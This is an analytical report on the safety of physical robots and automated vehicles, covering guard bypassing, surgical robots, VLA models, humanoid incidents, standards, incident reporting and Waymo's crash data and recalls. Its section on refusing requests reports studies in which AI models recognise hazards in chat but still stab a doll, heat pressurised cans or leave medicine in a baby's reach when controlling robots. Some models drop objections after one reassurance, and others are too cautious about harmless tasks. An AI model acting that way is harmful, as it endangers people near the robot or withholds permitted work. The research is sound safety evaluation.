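These numbers are small for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, and they are not evidence that the machines are unusually dangerous. They are still a reason for analysts to look closely at the short periods when people are inside the fence. If workers spent 5 per cent of their time there and half the deaths occurred there, an hour inside would be 19 times as dangerous as an hour outside.

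Workers sometimes bypass safeguards because they slow production. For example, a robot might jam ten times a shift. If stopping it, locking off the power, clearing the jam and restarting takes six minutes, and reaching past the guard takes 30 seconds, following the procedure adds 55 minutes to every shift. Designers who expected one jam a shift would have thought the procedure added only 5.5 minutes, and might reasonably have assumed that everyone would follow it.

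A manager who sees only the output figures may reward the faster worker without knowing why that worker is faster. After workers have cleared several hundred jams without injury, reaching in becomes the normal method, and new staff learn it from their colleagues. More training may help a little, but the incentive to reach in remains. Engineers would probably do better to fix the cause of the jams or let workers clear them from outside the fence.

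### Surgeons who take over

A surgeon normally controls a surgical robot's arms from a console, and if the robot fails, the team can restart it or continue the operation by another method. Analysts may count this ability as a safeguard.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) is the best-known study of how this worked in practice, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, including Leveson, analysed 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7 per cent of the reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6 per cent.

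Staff interrupted 1,104 of the procedures. They switched to a non-robotic method in 7.3 per cent of all reported cases, restarted the system in 3.1 per cent and rescheduled the operation in 2.5 per cent, sometimes doing more than one of these. Teams therefore used taking over as a safeguard hundreds of times, but the patient may spend longer under anaesthetic or need a larger incision as a result.

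Injuries, deaths and changes of surgical method were more than twice as common per procedure in complex fields such as heart surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. Part of the difference must come from the patients and the operations. Still, it would probably be wrong to assume that a surgeon is equally likely to take over successfully in every operation. A report to the regulator does not prove that the robot caused the harm, and the old rates should not be applied to the newer machines surgeons now use.

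Long use of a surgical robot could also weaken this safeguard. A surgeon who does nearly every operation with the robot gets less practice at the open surgery needed when the robot fails. The hospital would still list the surgeon as the backup, even though their skill at open surgery had declined.

### Foreseeable misuse or something only use can reveal

Companies probably should have anticipated most of this behaviour. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot foreseeable, and the choices of Tesla's competitors support that judgement. They were designing similar systems at about the same time, and many chose more cautious names and made it easier for drivers to share the steering. Likewise, a designer who visits a factory can see that workers under pressure take shortcuts. Analysts can record such behaviour using STPA, which treats the driver as a controller who may fail to brake. A plausible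 cause of that failure is that the driver believes the car has detected a stopped vehicle, as it has many times before.

Companies can reply that even if they know people may stop watching, they don't know how many will, how soon or in what circumstances. Nobody can observe how a year of regular use affects people before a system has regular users. People also adapt to each new safeguard. If a car suspends drivers for inattention, some will pay more attention and others will look for ways to fool the camera, such as wearing a hat, and the proportions are difficult to predict.

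The reply is convincing about the rate but not about the hazard. Uncertainty about how many errors drivers will catch is a reason to assume they will catch fewer, and analysts can calculate the risk if drivers catch 99, 90 or 80 per cent before anyone has driven the car. If the risk is acceptable only at 99 per cent, the company needs another safeguard or a narrower operational design domain. The reply is also weaker now than it was for the first makers of supervised driving systems, who had little experience to draw on. A company releasing one in 2026 can use NHTSA's review of 956 crashes.

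The rate at which drivers correct the system's errors still has to be measured in service. A carmaker could record both corrected and uncorrected errors, including those that cause no crash, and compare drivers in their first month of using the system with those in their second year. It should decide before release what result would make it restrict the system. With the invented figures above, a fall in the rate from 99 to 98 per cent would double the number of crashes, and a company that waited for crash reports would discover the fall much later.

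## Robots whose tasks cannot be listed in advance

A driver-assistance system has a few known functions, so analysts can at least ask how people might misuse each one. Developers of general-purpose robots want their robots to accept almost any request in ordinary language. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that was asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelves. Such a robot has no separate watering-can function for an analyst to examine.

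### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, and train it further on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. The robot then repeats a short loop:

1. The network converts the latest camera images and the words of the instruction into numbers.
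2. From these numbers it calculates the next movement, such as how far to shift and turn the gripper and whether to close it.
3. The arm's controller converts the movement into motor commands, and the arm moves.
4. The cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

An early VLA called RT-2 treated movements as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). For example, if the gripper can shift up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, developers can divide that range into 256 positions about 0.4 millimetres apart. One token then sets the sideways movement, and other tokens set the height and rotation. Some newer VLAs calculate a series of movements at once, without tokens.

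The network never has to name its task or state what it expects to happen. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because the network learns by imitating demonstrations, it does not learn to decline a task. It also cannot refuse in words, because it outputs only movements.

Other robots use a general model such as GPT-6 Astra as an agent. The agent takes images as input, calls motion tools such as "pick up the object at this point", and can refuse in words. Gemini Robotics 2 combines the two designs, with a reasoning model that plans the steps and a VLA that carries them out.

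### Thirty thousand tasks

Suppose a household robot can perform 20 actions on 50 objects in 30 locations. That gives 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 combinations, and the number grows quickly when other things vary:

| What varies | Cases |
|---|---|
| Object, action and location | 30,000 |
| The same, with nobody, an adult, a child or a pet nearby | 120,000 |
| The same, with ten ways of wording each request | 1.2 million |
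| Any two of the original 30,000 tasks, one after the other | 900 million |

An analyst spending five minutes on each case would need 2,500 hours for the first row alone. The last row matters because the order of steps can make a task dangerous. For example, a robot can safely wipe a hob before switching it on, but not after.

Many of the combinations are nonsense, and analysts can group others, since most hot objects are dangerous to a child for the same reason. Analysts can also start from the harm instead of the task, as STPA does. Chang and colleagues did this for a test of household robots, using safety standards and insurance surveys to list 57 possible causes of harm. They kept 17 that a robot arm could bring about in their simulator and had to drop some real dangers, such as gas leaks. Even so, a list of the ways people get hurt at home is manageable.

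The two lists are hard to connect. Closing a microwave is harmless unless a cat is in the path of the door. An analyst can easily write "the robot closes a door on an animal", but would need to do the same for every ordinary request that some arrangement of the room makes dangerous. In practice, developers rely on the model to identify many of these dangerous cases, so the robot's safety depends on how accurately the model does so.

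### Refusing a request and noticing a danger

A model that refuses requests because their words describe something harmful may still fail to detect that an innocent request is dangerous in a particular room. Detecting that danger is a separate ability and is harder to test.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models recognise physical danger, using questions and no robot. One test used 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average, but the best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74 per cent. In a separate test, models saw images and a robot's stated limits, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and had to point to objects it could handle safely. Their choices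 broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Newer models probably do better on such questions, but a model that answers them correctly may still act unsafely when it controls a robot.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave models control of a real two-armed robot and a simulated copy, and made five dangerous requests. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded mundane, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when asked in text for instructions. They refused in 19 per cent of simulated trials and 18 per cent of 612 real ones when they controlled the robot by choosing gripper positions. In another 252 real trials, three of the models set the joint angles instead and refused in 41 per cent.

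In the real gripper trials, the models' refusals depended heavily on the kind of danger. They refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 trials, but refused in only eight of the 254 trials that involved heating the can or putting a lithium power bank in water, and in none of the 120 that involved putting a screwdriver in a toaster. In the 174 trials where they complied with a request to heat the can, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these hazards in text. Better labelling would not be enough, because in simulation the researchers told the models what the objects were, and they still never refused the tasks involving the can, the power bank or the toaster.

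The results are limited because each request had only one wording and stabbing a doll injures nobody. Of the 69 refusals made before the robot moved towards the doll, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant. These limitations do not easily explain the near-total failure to refuse the requests involving the can, the power bank and the toaster.

Chang and colleagues ran a broader test, entirely in simulation. They built 91 household scenes in which the only safe course was not to carry out the instruction, and worded each instruction in three ways. Twelve models first judged whether each instruction was risky, then controlled a robot arm in the same scenes. Five of them scored as follows:

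| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot failed at the task. The simulator does not model heat or injury, so "harm" here means that the objects reached a dangerous arrangement.

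Across all twelve models, harm was about twice as common when only the image revealed the danger (49.7 per cent) as when the original instruction stated it (25.2 per cent). The models did worst with poisons, such as medicine placed within a baby's reach, where they refused 6.7 per cent of the time and caused harm 61.1 per cent of the time. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent, so they had been failing to use some of the knowledge they already had.

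*SayDo* (2026), based on 11,480 episodes, reports that three models with openly available weights carried out dangerous instructions far more often in a robot simulator than they recommended them in chat, usually after flagging the hazard. Three closed models showed no such gap, whereas Sun and colleagues found one in all seven closed models they tested. The tasks and prompts differed, so the size of the gap probably depends on the set-up. The closed models in *SayDo* either dropped their objections after a single reassurance or were too cautious about harmless tasks.

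VLAs cause less harm in these tests, but mainly because they are less capable. Chang and colleagues found that π0.5, a widely studied VLA, caused harm in 19 per cent of episodes. After they trained it on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose to 34.6 per cent. A low harm rate in a less capable robot is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a more capable successor. Neither version ever declined to act. A third version, which other researchers had trained for safety, caused harm in 20.9 per cent of episodes.

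### Changed words and changed scenes

Testing a robot with one wording of a task may not reveal what it will do with another. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100 per cent of runs when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2 per cent when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another scene, "fire up the stove" always worked and "turn on the stove" worked 6 per cent of the time. They compared hundreds of pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance may explain some smaller differences, but it does not explain gaps this large.

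Usually a misunderstood request just leaves the job undone. If the request was to switch the hot plate off, though, that is dangerous.

A robot can also cope with rephrasing for a bad reason. Watts and Cui cite an earlier benchmark in which rewording did not reduce success, but neither did nonsense, because the robot repeated a memorised movement whatever it was told. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measures this with a "language share":

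language share = (success with the right instruction − success with a wrong one) / success with the right instruction

If a robot completes a task 90 per cent of the time when given the right instruction and 81 per cent of the time when given a wrong one, its language share is 10 per cent. It would pass most tests that rephrase the instruction, even though the instruction has little effect on what it does.

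Changes to the scene need separate tests from rephrased instructions. In simulations in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model Cosmos Policy ranked second for robustness to changes such as a shifted camera, but fifth for success with rephrased instructions. A robot may also complete a task but act unsafely along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated run that succeeded despite a spike in contact force lasting no more than one control step. A tester who recorded only the objects' final positions would have missed the spike.

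### The Unitree and Figure cases

There is little evidence about how such robots fail outside the laboratory. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, reports that it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but the best-known incidents happened during tests. Nobody has published these robots' operating hours or near misses, so the low number of known injuries is weak evidence that they are safe.

People often confuse two incidents involving Unitree's H1. In one, shown in a video that spread in early May 2025, an H1 hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory began to flail its arms and legs. It knocked over equipment and forced two men to back away, according to Ngo's *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (2025). heise online's *Malfunction* reported that nobody was hurt. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025),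 states that the robot "attacked" an engineer, but the other reports describe uncontrolled movement. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggested that the tether may have made the robot register a loss of balance and correct for it violently. This explanation is plausible, but no public investigation appears to have confirmed it by late 2026.

The second H1, which belonged to a team developing remotely piloted fighting robots, thrashed about in July 2025. Its owner, Cix Liv, blamed human error, saying the team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground (VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). If Liv is right, a HAZOP team could have found the problem by applying the guide word "no" to the condition "feet on the ground". Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey mentions reports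 of a malfunction but not Liv's explanation.

The two cases show how dangerous a humanoid's limbs can be, but they are not evidence of how well a VLA judges a task, because neither robot was carrying out an everyday request.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, alleging that it had dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). According to the complaint, as summarised by the law firm DDG, impact tests showed that the F.02 robot could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult skull. Yang and colleagues report the alleged force as more than double that needed. The complaint also alleges that a robot dented a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and that Figure had no formal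 system for tracking such near misses.

Figure responded that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would refute his claims in court, according to *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025). No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026, and one might not settle the question of force because the suit is about wrongful dismissal. If the allegations are true, Figure discounted a hazard that its own safety chief had named and for which it had test data.

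### Limits on force and speed

Engineers can limit a robot's force and speed without knowing what it will be asked to do, and the limits work the same way whether it is folding towels or carrying a watering can. The energy of an impact is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy.

Limiting a robot's force protects people less well once the robot picks something up. Suppose a gripper presses on someone with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. This is a firm push if the force is spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but the pressure is 1,000 times higher if the same force goes through a knife tip of one square millimetre.

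| Hazard | Does a limit on force and speed help? |
|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Yes |
| The arm touches a person while holding a knife | Partly, because a small force can still cut |
| The robot leaves a hot pan near a child | No |
| The robot puts medicine within a baby's reach | No |
| The robot puts a pressurised can on a lit burner | No |
| A humanoid falls on someone after an emergency stop | No, because gravity supplies the force |

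A robot can set down a hot pan slowly and gently but still put it in an unsafe place. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 13 categories of hazard, therefore lists excessive force and unsafe closeness to heat as separate problems.

The main standards also work best when a robot's tasks are known in advance. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding space. The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on limiting force and pressure for robots that share a space with people. The company that installs the robot must assess the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. These requirements suit a robot that loads the same machine every day, but if a robot accepts any request, the installer has no single intended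 use to assess.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that may touch people. It requires the maker to assess risks and reduce them first through design, then through protective measures, and last through warnings. It also names wrong autonomous decisions as a source of hazards. These could include leaving a pan near a child, but the maker still has to anticipate that situation. Meeting the standard is useful evidence about a robot's safety in collisions, but much weaker evidence that it will make safe decisions.

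### Safety controllers and restricted task lists

A separate safety controller can enforce limits even when the AI is wrong. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and for a physical emergency brake. Keeping these separate from the model is sensible because the model's mistakes then cannot switch them off. But such a controller checks only the robot's movements and not their purpose. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examined control software that only kept the robot within set bounds and speeds. Under this software, GPT-6 Astra did not refuse in any of 15 trials of hazardous household tasks, and it completed the harm in four.

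The same study proposes a check before the robot first moves, in which the model receives the camera images and is asked whether it would carry out the instruction. Chang and colleagues found that most models judged risk well when asked directly, which suggests that the check would catch many dangers. However, it could also block harmless tasks, and a model that mistakes a doll for a bag will probably make the same mistake during the check.

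A single check also misses a child who walks in later. Repeating the check takes time, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre during a two-second check. Smaller models respond faster, but Jindal and colleagues found them generally worse at judging danger.

According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the company's reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. This should prevent some collisions, provided the model detects the person. It does not protect a child from being burned by a hot pan that the robot put down ten minutes before the child arrived.

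The remaining option is to restrict what the robot may do. Ten objects, three actions and five locations give 150 combinations, which an analyst could examine in under two days at five minutes each. This restores the finite list that hazard analysis needs, but the robot loses much of the flexibility that makes it attractive. Some dangers would still depend on the scene. For example, almost any list would include "close the microwave", and the robot would still have to check that there was no cat inside.

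Restricting where the robot can put objects may therefore be more useful than listing approved requests. A maker could allow it to put pans only on the hob or in the sink, and medicines only in a high cupboard, whatever its owner asks for. If the robot treats every pan as hot, it does not have to judge the temperature or predict where a child will be. It still has to recognise a pan, and because it could not put one on the table, its owner would have to carry dinner there.

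## How failures are detected and reported after release

If a household robot puts a hot pan within a child's reach and the child never touches it, probably nobody will record the mistake. Before engineers can fix a hazard their analysis missed, somebody has to notice an event, tell someone who can investigate it, and recognise that it could happen again. Often this doesn't happen, and the law requires companies to report only some events.

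### From an event to a recognised hazard

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Sixteen days later, NHTSA opened a review covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes and no reports from Tesla. The cars presumably log their speed, so Tesla could check the allegation far more thoroughly than anyone with a phone, but it would need a reason to examine the logs.

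Video is only one of the routes by which a hazard can come to light:

| Route | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard logs | Slight contacts, exact speeds and positions | Anything the sensors or software did not register |
| Company monitoring | Patterns that engineers search for | Behaviour nobody has thought to search for |
| Bystander video | Conspicuous behaviour in busy places | Events on quiet streets, in homes and in most factories |
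| Police citations | Traffic violations that an officer or camera records | Behaviour that is dangerous but legal |
| Complaints and petitions | Problems that frighten or annoy people | Hazards that people have grown used to |
| Mandatory reports | Events that meet a legal trigger | Events that fall short of it |

Vehicle logs capture even very light collisions. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. But logs can also contain the software's mistakes. When Cruise's car hit the pedestrian in San Francisco, it recorded a side impact, so an engineer searching the logs for frontal collisions might have missed the crash.

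Companies also control what outsiders learn from their logs, as Cruise's incomplete briefings showed. NHTSA first heard of the school bus violations from the news.

One remedy is to collect reports from more people. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and found that this matters most when each person has only part of the information. After a robotaxi blocks a street, for example, a firefighter, a passenger and a remote agent may each know something the others do not. Employees may also stay silent if a report could lead to a fine. To address this in American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system that protects its users' identities.

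### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version of the rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems such as Autopilot. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A company has five days to report after it learns of a crash, even from a news story it has not verified, if:

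- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only)

Companies must report a less serious crash of an automated driving system by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something. They do not have to file these monthly reports for Level 2 systems. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

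The earlier version of the reporting scheme required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and to report every automated-driving crash, however minor. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), agency staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for a three-year extension of the scheme.

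The higher damage threshold for reporting removes many trivial reports, but it could also hide a real fault. For example, if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind taps its bumper, causing $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash. Fifty such crashes could reveal a braking problem that would not be clear from one.

A larger gap comes from the order's definition of a crash as a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death:

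| Event | Federal report required? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, causing $200 of damage | Yes, monthly, because the robotaxi struck the car |
| Another driver taps a stopped robotaxi, causing $600 of damage | No |
| A Level 2 car hits a parked car and needs towing, with no injury or airbag deployment | No |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing, without contact | No |
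| A robotaxi enters a closed freeway lane and hits nothing | No |
| A robotaxi blocks a fire engine for 40 minutes | No |

The events involving the school bus, the closed lane and the fire engine could easily be the most dangerous in the table. NHTSA can investigate events without a crash, as it did with the school buses, but it has to learn about them from sources other than crash reports.

### California's rules

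California has begun to collect some of what the federal order leaves out. Under rules issued in April 2026, companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven as well as collisions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, police officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation by a driverless vehicle. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

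The state will also penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That would cover the fire engine incident in the table, though 30 minutes is a long delay for somebody waiting for an ambulance.

A police notice would reveal the school bus and closed-lane incidents only if an officer saw them. Once the DMV learns of a problem, it can limit a fleet's size, speed or location without waiting for a crash. It barred Waymo from California's freeways after the company's cars drove through construction zones (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026)).

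### Medical, workplace and European rules

Other machines come under different laws, with different triggers:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| US medical device rules | Hospital | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |
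| US workplace rules | Employer | Death | 8 hours |
| US workplace rules | Employer | Admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Reason to believe that a machine presents a risk | Immediately |

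Only the medical rules in the table, which cover surgical robots, explicitly require reports of harmless malfunctions. This helps explain why malfunctions, most of them harmless, made up about three-quarters of the surgical robot reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed. A similar rule for robotaxis would cover a car that passes a school bus without hurting anyone, since a repeat could kill a child.

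The workplace reporting rules apply whatever machine caused the injury. They do not require a report when a robot arm swings through the spot where a worker stood a second earlier, or when a worker breaks a finger but does not need a hospital stay. The employer has to make the report, so the robot's maker may not learn of an accident that could also happen to its other customers.

The AI Act's reporting duty is not yet very useful for robots. Under the Act as first passed, a robot could count as high-risk if it used AI as a safety component and the law required an outside body to assess the robot. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

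The Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It does not list which accidents must be reported and relies on manufacturers to recognise a risk. But it requires some autonomous machines to keep records of their safety-related decisions for a year, which should help investigators once they know something went wrong.

These schemes cover some robots poorly. NHTSA's order applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it probably excludes a delivery robot that travels on sidewalks. In the United States, the maker of a household robot must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that points to a seriously hazardous defect. But the company must first decide that the robot has a defect and is not just performing poorly. A near miss in a developer's own laboratory, like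 the one alleged at Figure, need not reach any regulator.

### Why crash counts cannot rank systems

A count of reported crashes is of little use without the distance driven. Take three imaginary fleets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 50 million | 5 million | Not published |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.8 | 2.0 | Unknown |

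Fleet A has four times as many crashes as Fleet B but fewer than half as many per mile. Fleet C has fewer crashes per mile than Fleet A only if it drove more than 12.5 million miles. For a factory or household robot, the equivalent of miles driven would be hours of use near people, which manufacturers rarely publish.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), because other companies published little or no mileage data and no national rule required them to publish it.

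The crash reports need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then excluded about a quarter of those, for example because a person had been driving. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and some companies had redacted the whole text. The federal order lets companies request confidentiality for the three items that an analyst looking for a hazard that earlier analysis missed would probably want most: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative.

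Companies also fill in the same form differently. In the 2,450 incidents analyzed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), Waymo's driverless cars are listed with the driver type "none" and Cruise's with "remote". A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

Towing is also a misleading sign of a serious crash, because fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing accidents made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones. No backing accidents remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

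Automating the analysis does not remove these problems. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives the companies had written. Point-of-contact data indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. In at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the narrative did not mention the airbag.

### Waymo's crash rate and human drivers

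The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, adjusting for place, hour and day of the week. The adjustment matters because Waymo's cars drive a lot at night, when people crash more often. Human drivers with the same pattern of driving would have a crash rate 1.41 to 1.71 times the local average.

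| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates a reduction of 359 crashes with injuries, including 189 between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

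An independent study by Teoh and colleagues supports the result. They read the narratives themselves and compared crashes over about 50 million Waymo miles with police records. They found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, the latter almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The comparison covers only one company's cars on ordinary streets, not freeways, and fatal crashes are still too rare to compare separately. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it the right benchmark for the effect on road safety today, but it doesn't show whether the cars drive as well as a careful person.

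Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. In Jang's comparison, 28 per cent of crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66 per cent for human drivers, but the figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44 per cent. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount to injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the reduction in injuries.

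### How a low crash rate can coexist with a new hazard

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by crash type. In its data up to June 2026, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, a reduction of 96 per cent. For rear-end collisions, the reduction was 48 per cent.

A rare type of crash can become more common even while the total falls. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance, including two that involve children near school buses. A robotaxi fleet has 180 injury crashes over the same distance, including ten of that type. The fleet has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall but five times as many involving children near school buses. If engineers then reduced the ten to two, the overall reduction would rise only to 82.8 per cent, so both the hazard and the repair would be hard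 to detect from the overall figure.

Such hazards are even harder to find when there are few crashes to study. Teoh and colleagues calculated that Waymo vehicles crashed with cyclists at a rate 19 per cent higher than human drivers, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. In Waymo's later data, which cover far more miles, its vehicles had 86 per cent fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers did.

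In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a pattern of incidents that share a feature a "risk hot spot". In a deliberately extreme thought experiment, driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept this as a success. Koopman therefore treats a lower overall crash rate as one requirement among several, so a good average cannot compensate for an increased risk to one group.

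Against this argument, Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. A company can often act on both arguments by keeping its service running and restricting it only where and when the hazard arises, as the Austin school district asked Waymo to do. The arguments conflict only if the restrictions would lead so many people to drive themselves that the extra crashes would cause more harm than the restrictions prevented.

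## Whether fixes hold and how the analysis is kept current

Restricting where a fleet drives removes a hazard only while the restriction lasts. After that, safety depends on the fix. Waymo limited its cars' freeway driving three times in 2026, each time because cars had entered lanes closed for construction. The case is a useful test of whether a company can eliminate a hazard it knows about.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

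Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The spring events below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended on 2 July. The autumn events come from Waymo's November recall report, as summarised by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

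| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | First event in Phoenix: the software does not recognise a ramp closure sign and drives past it into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more events of the same kind in Phoenix |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee begins its review, and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
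| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
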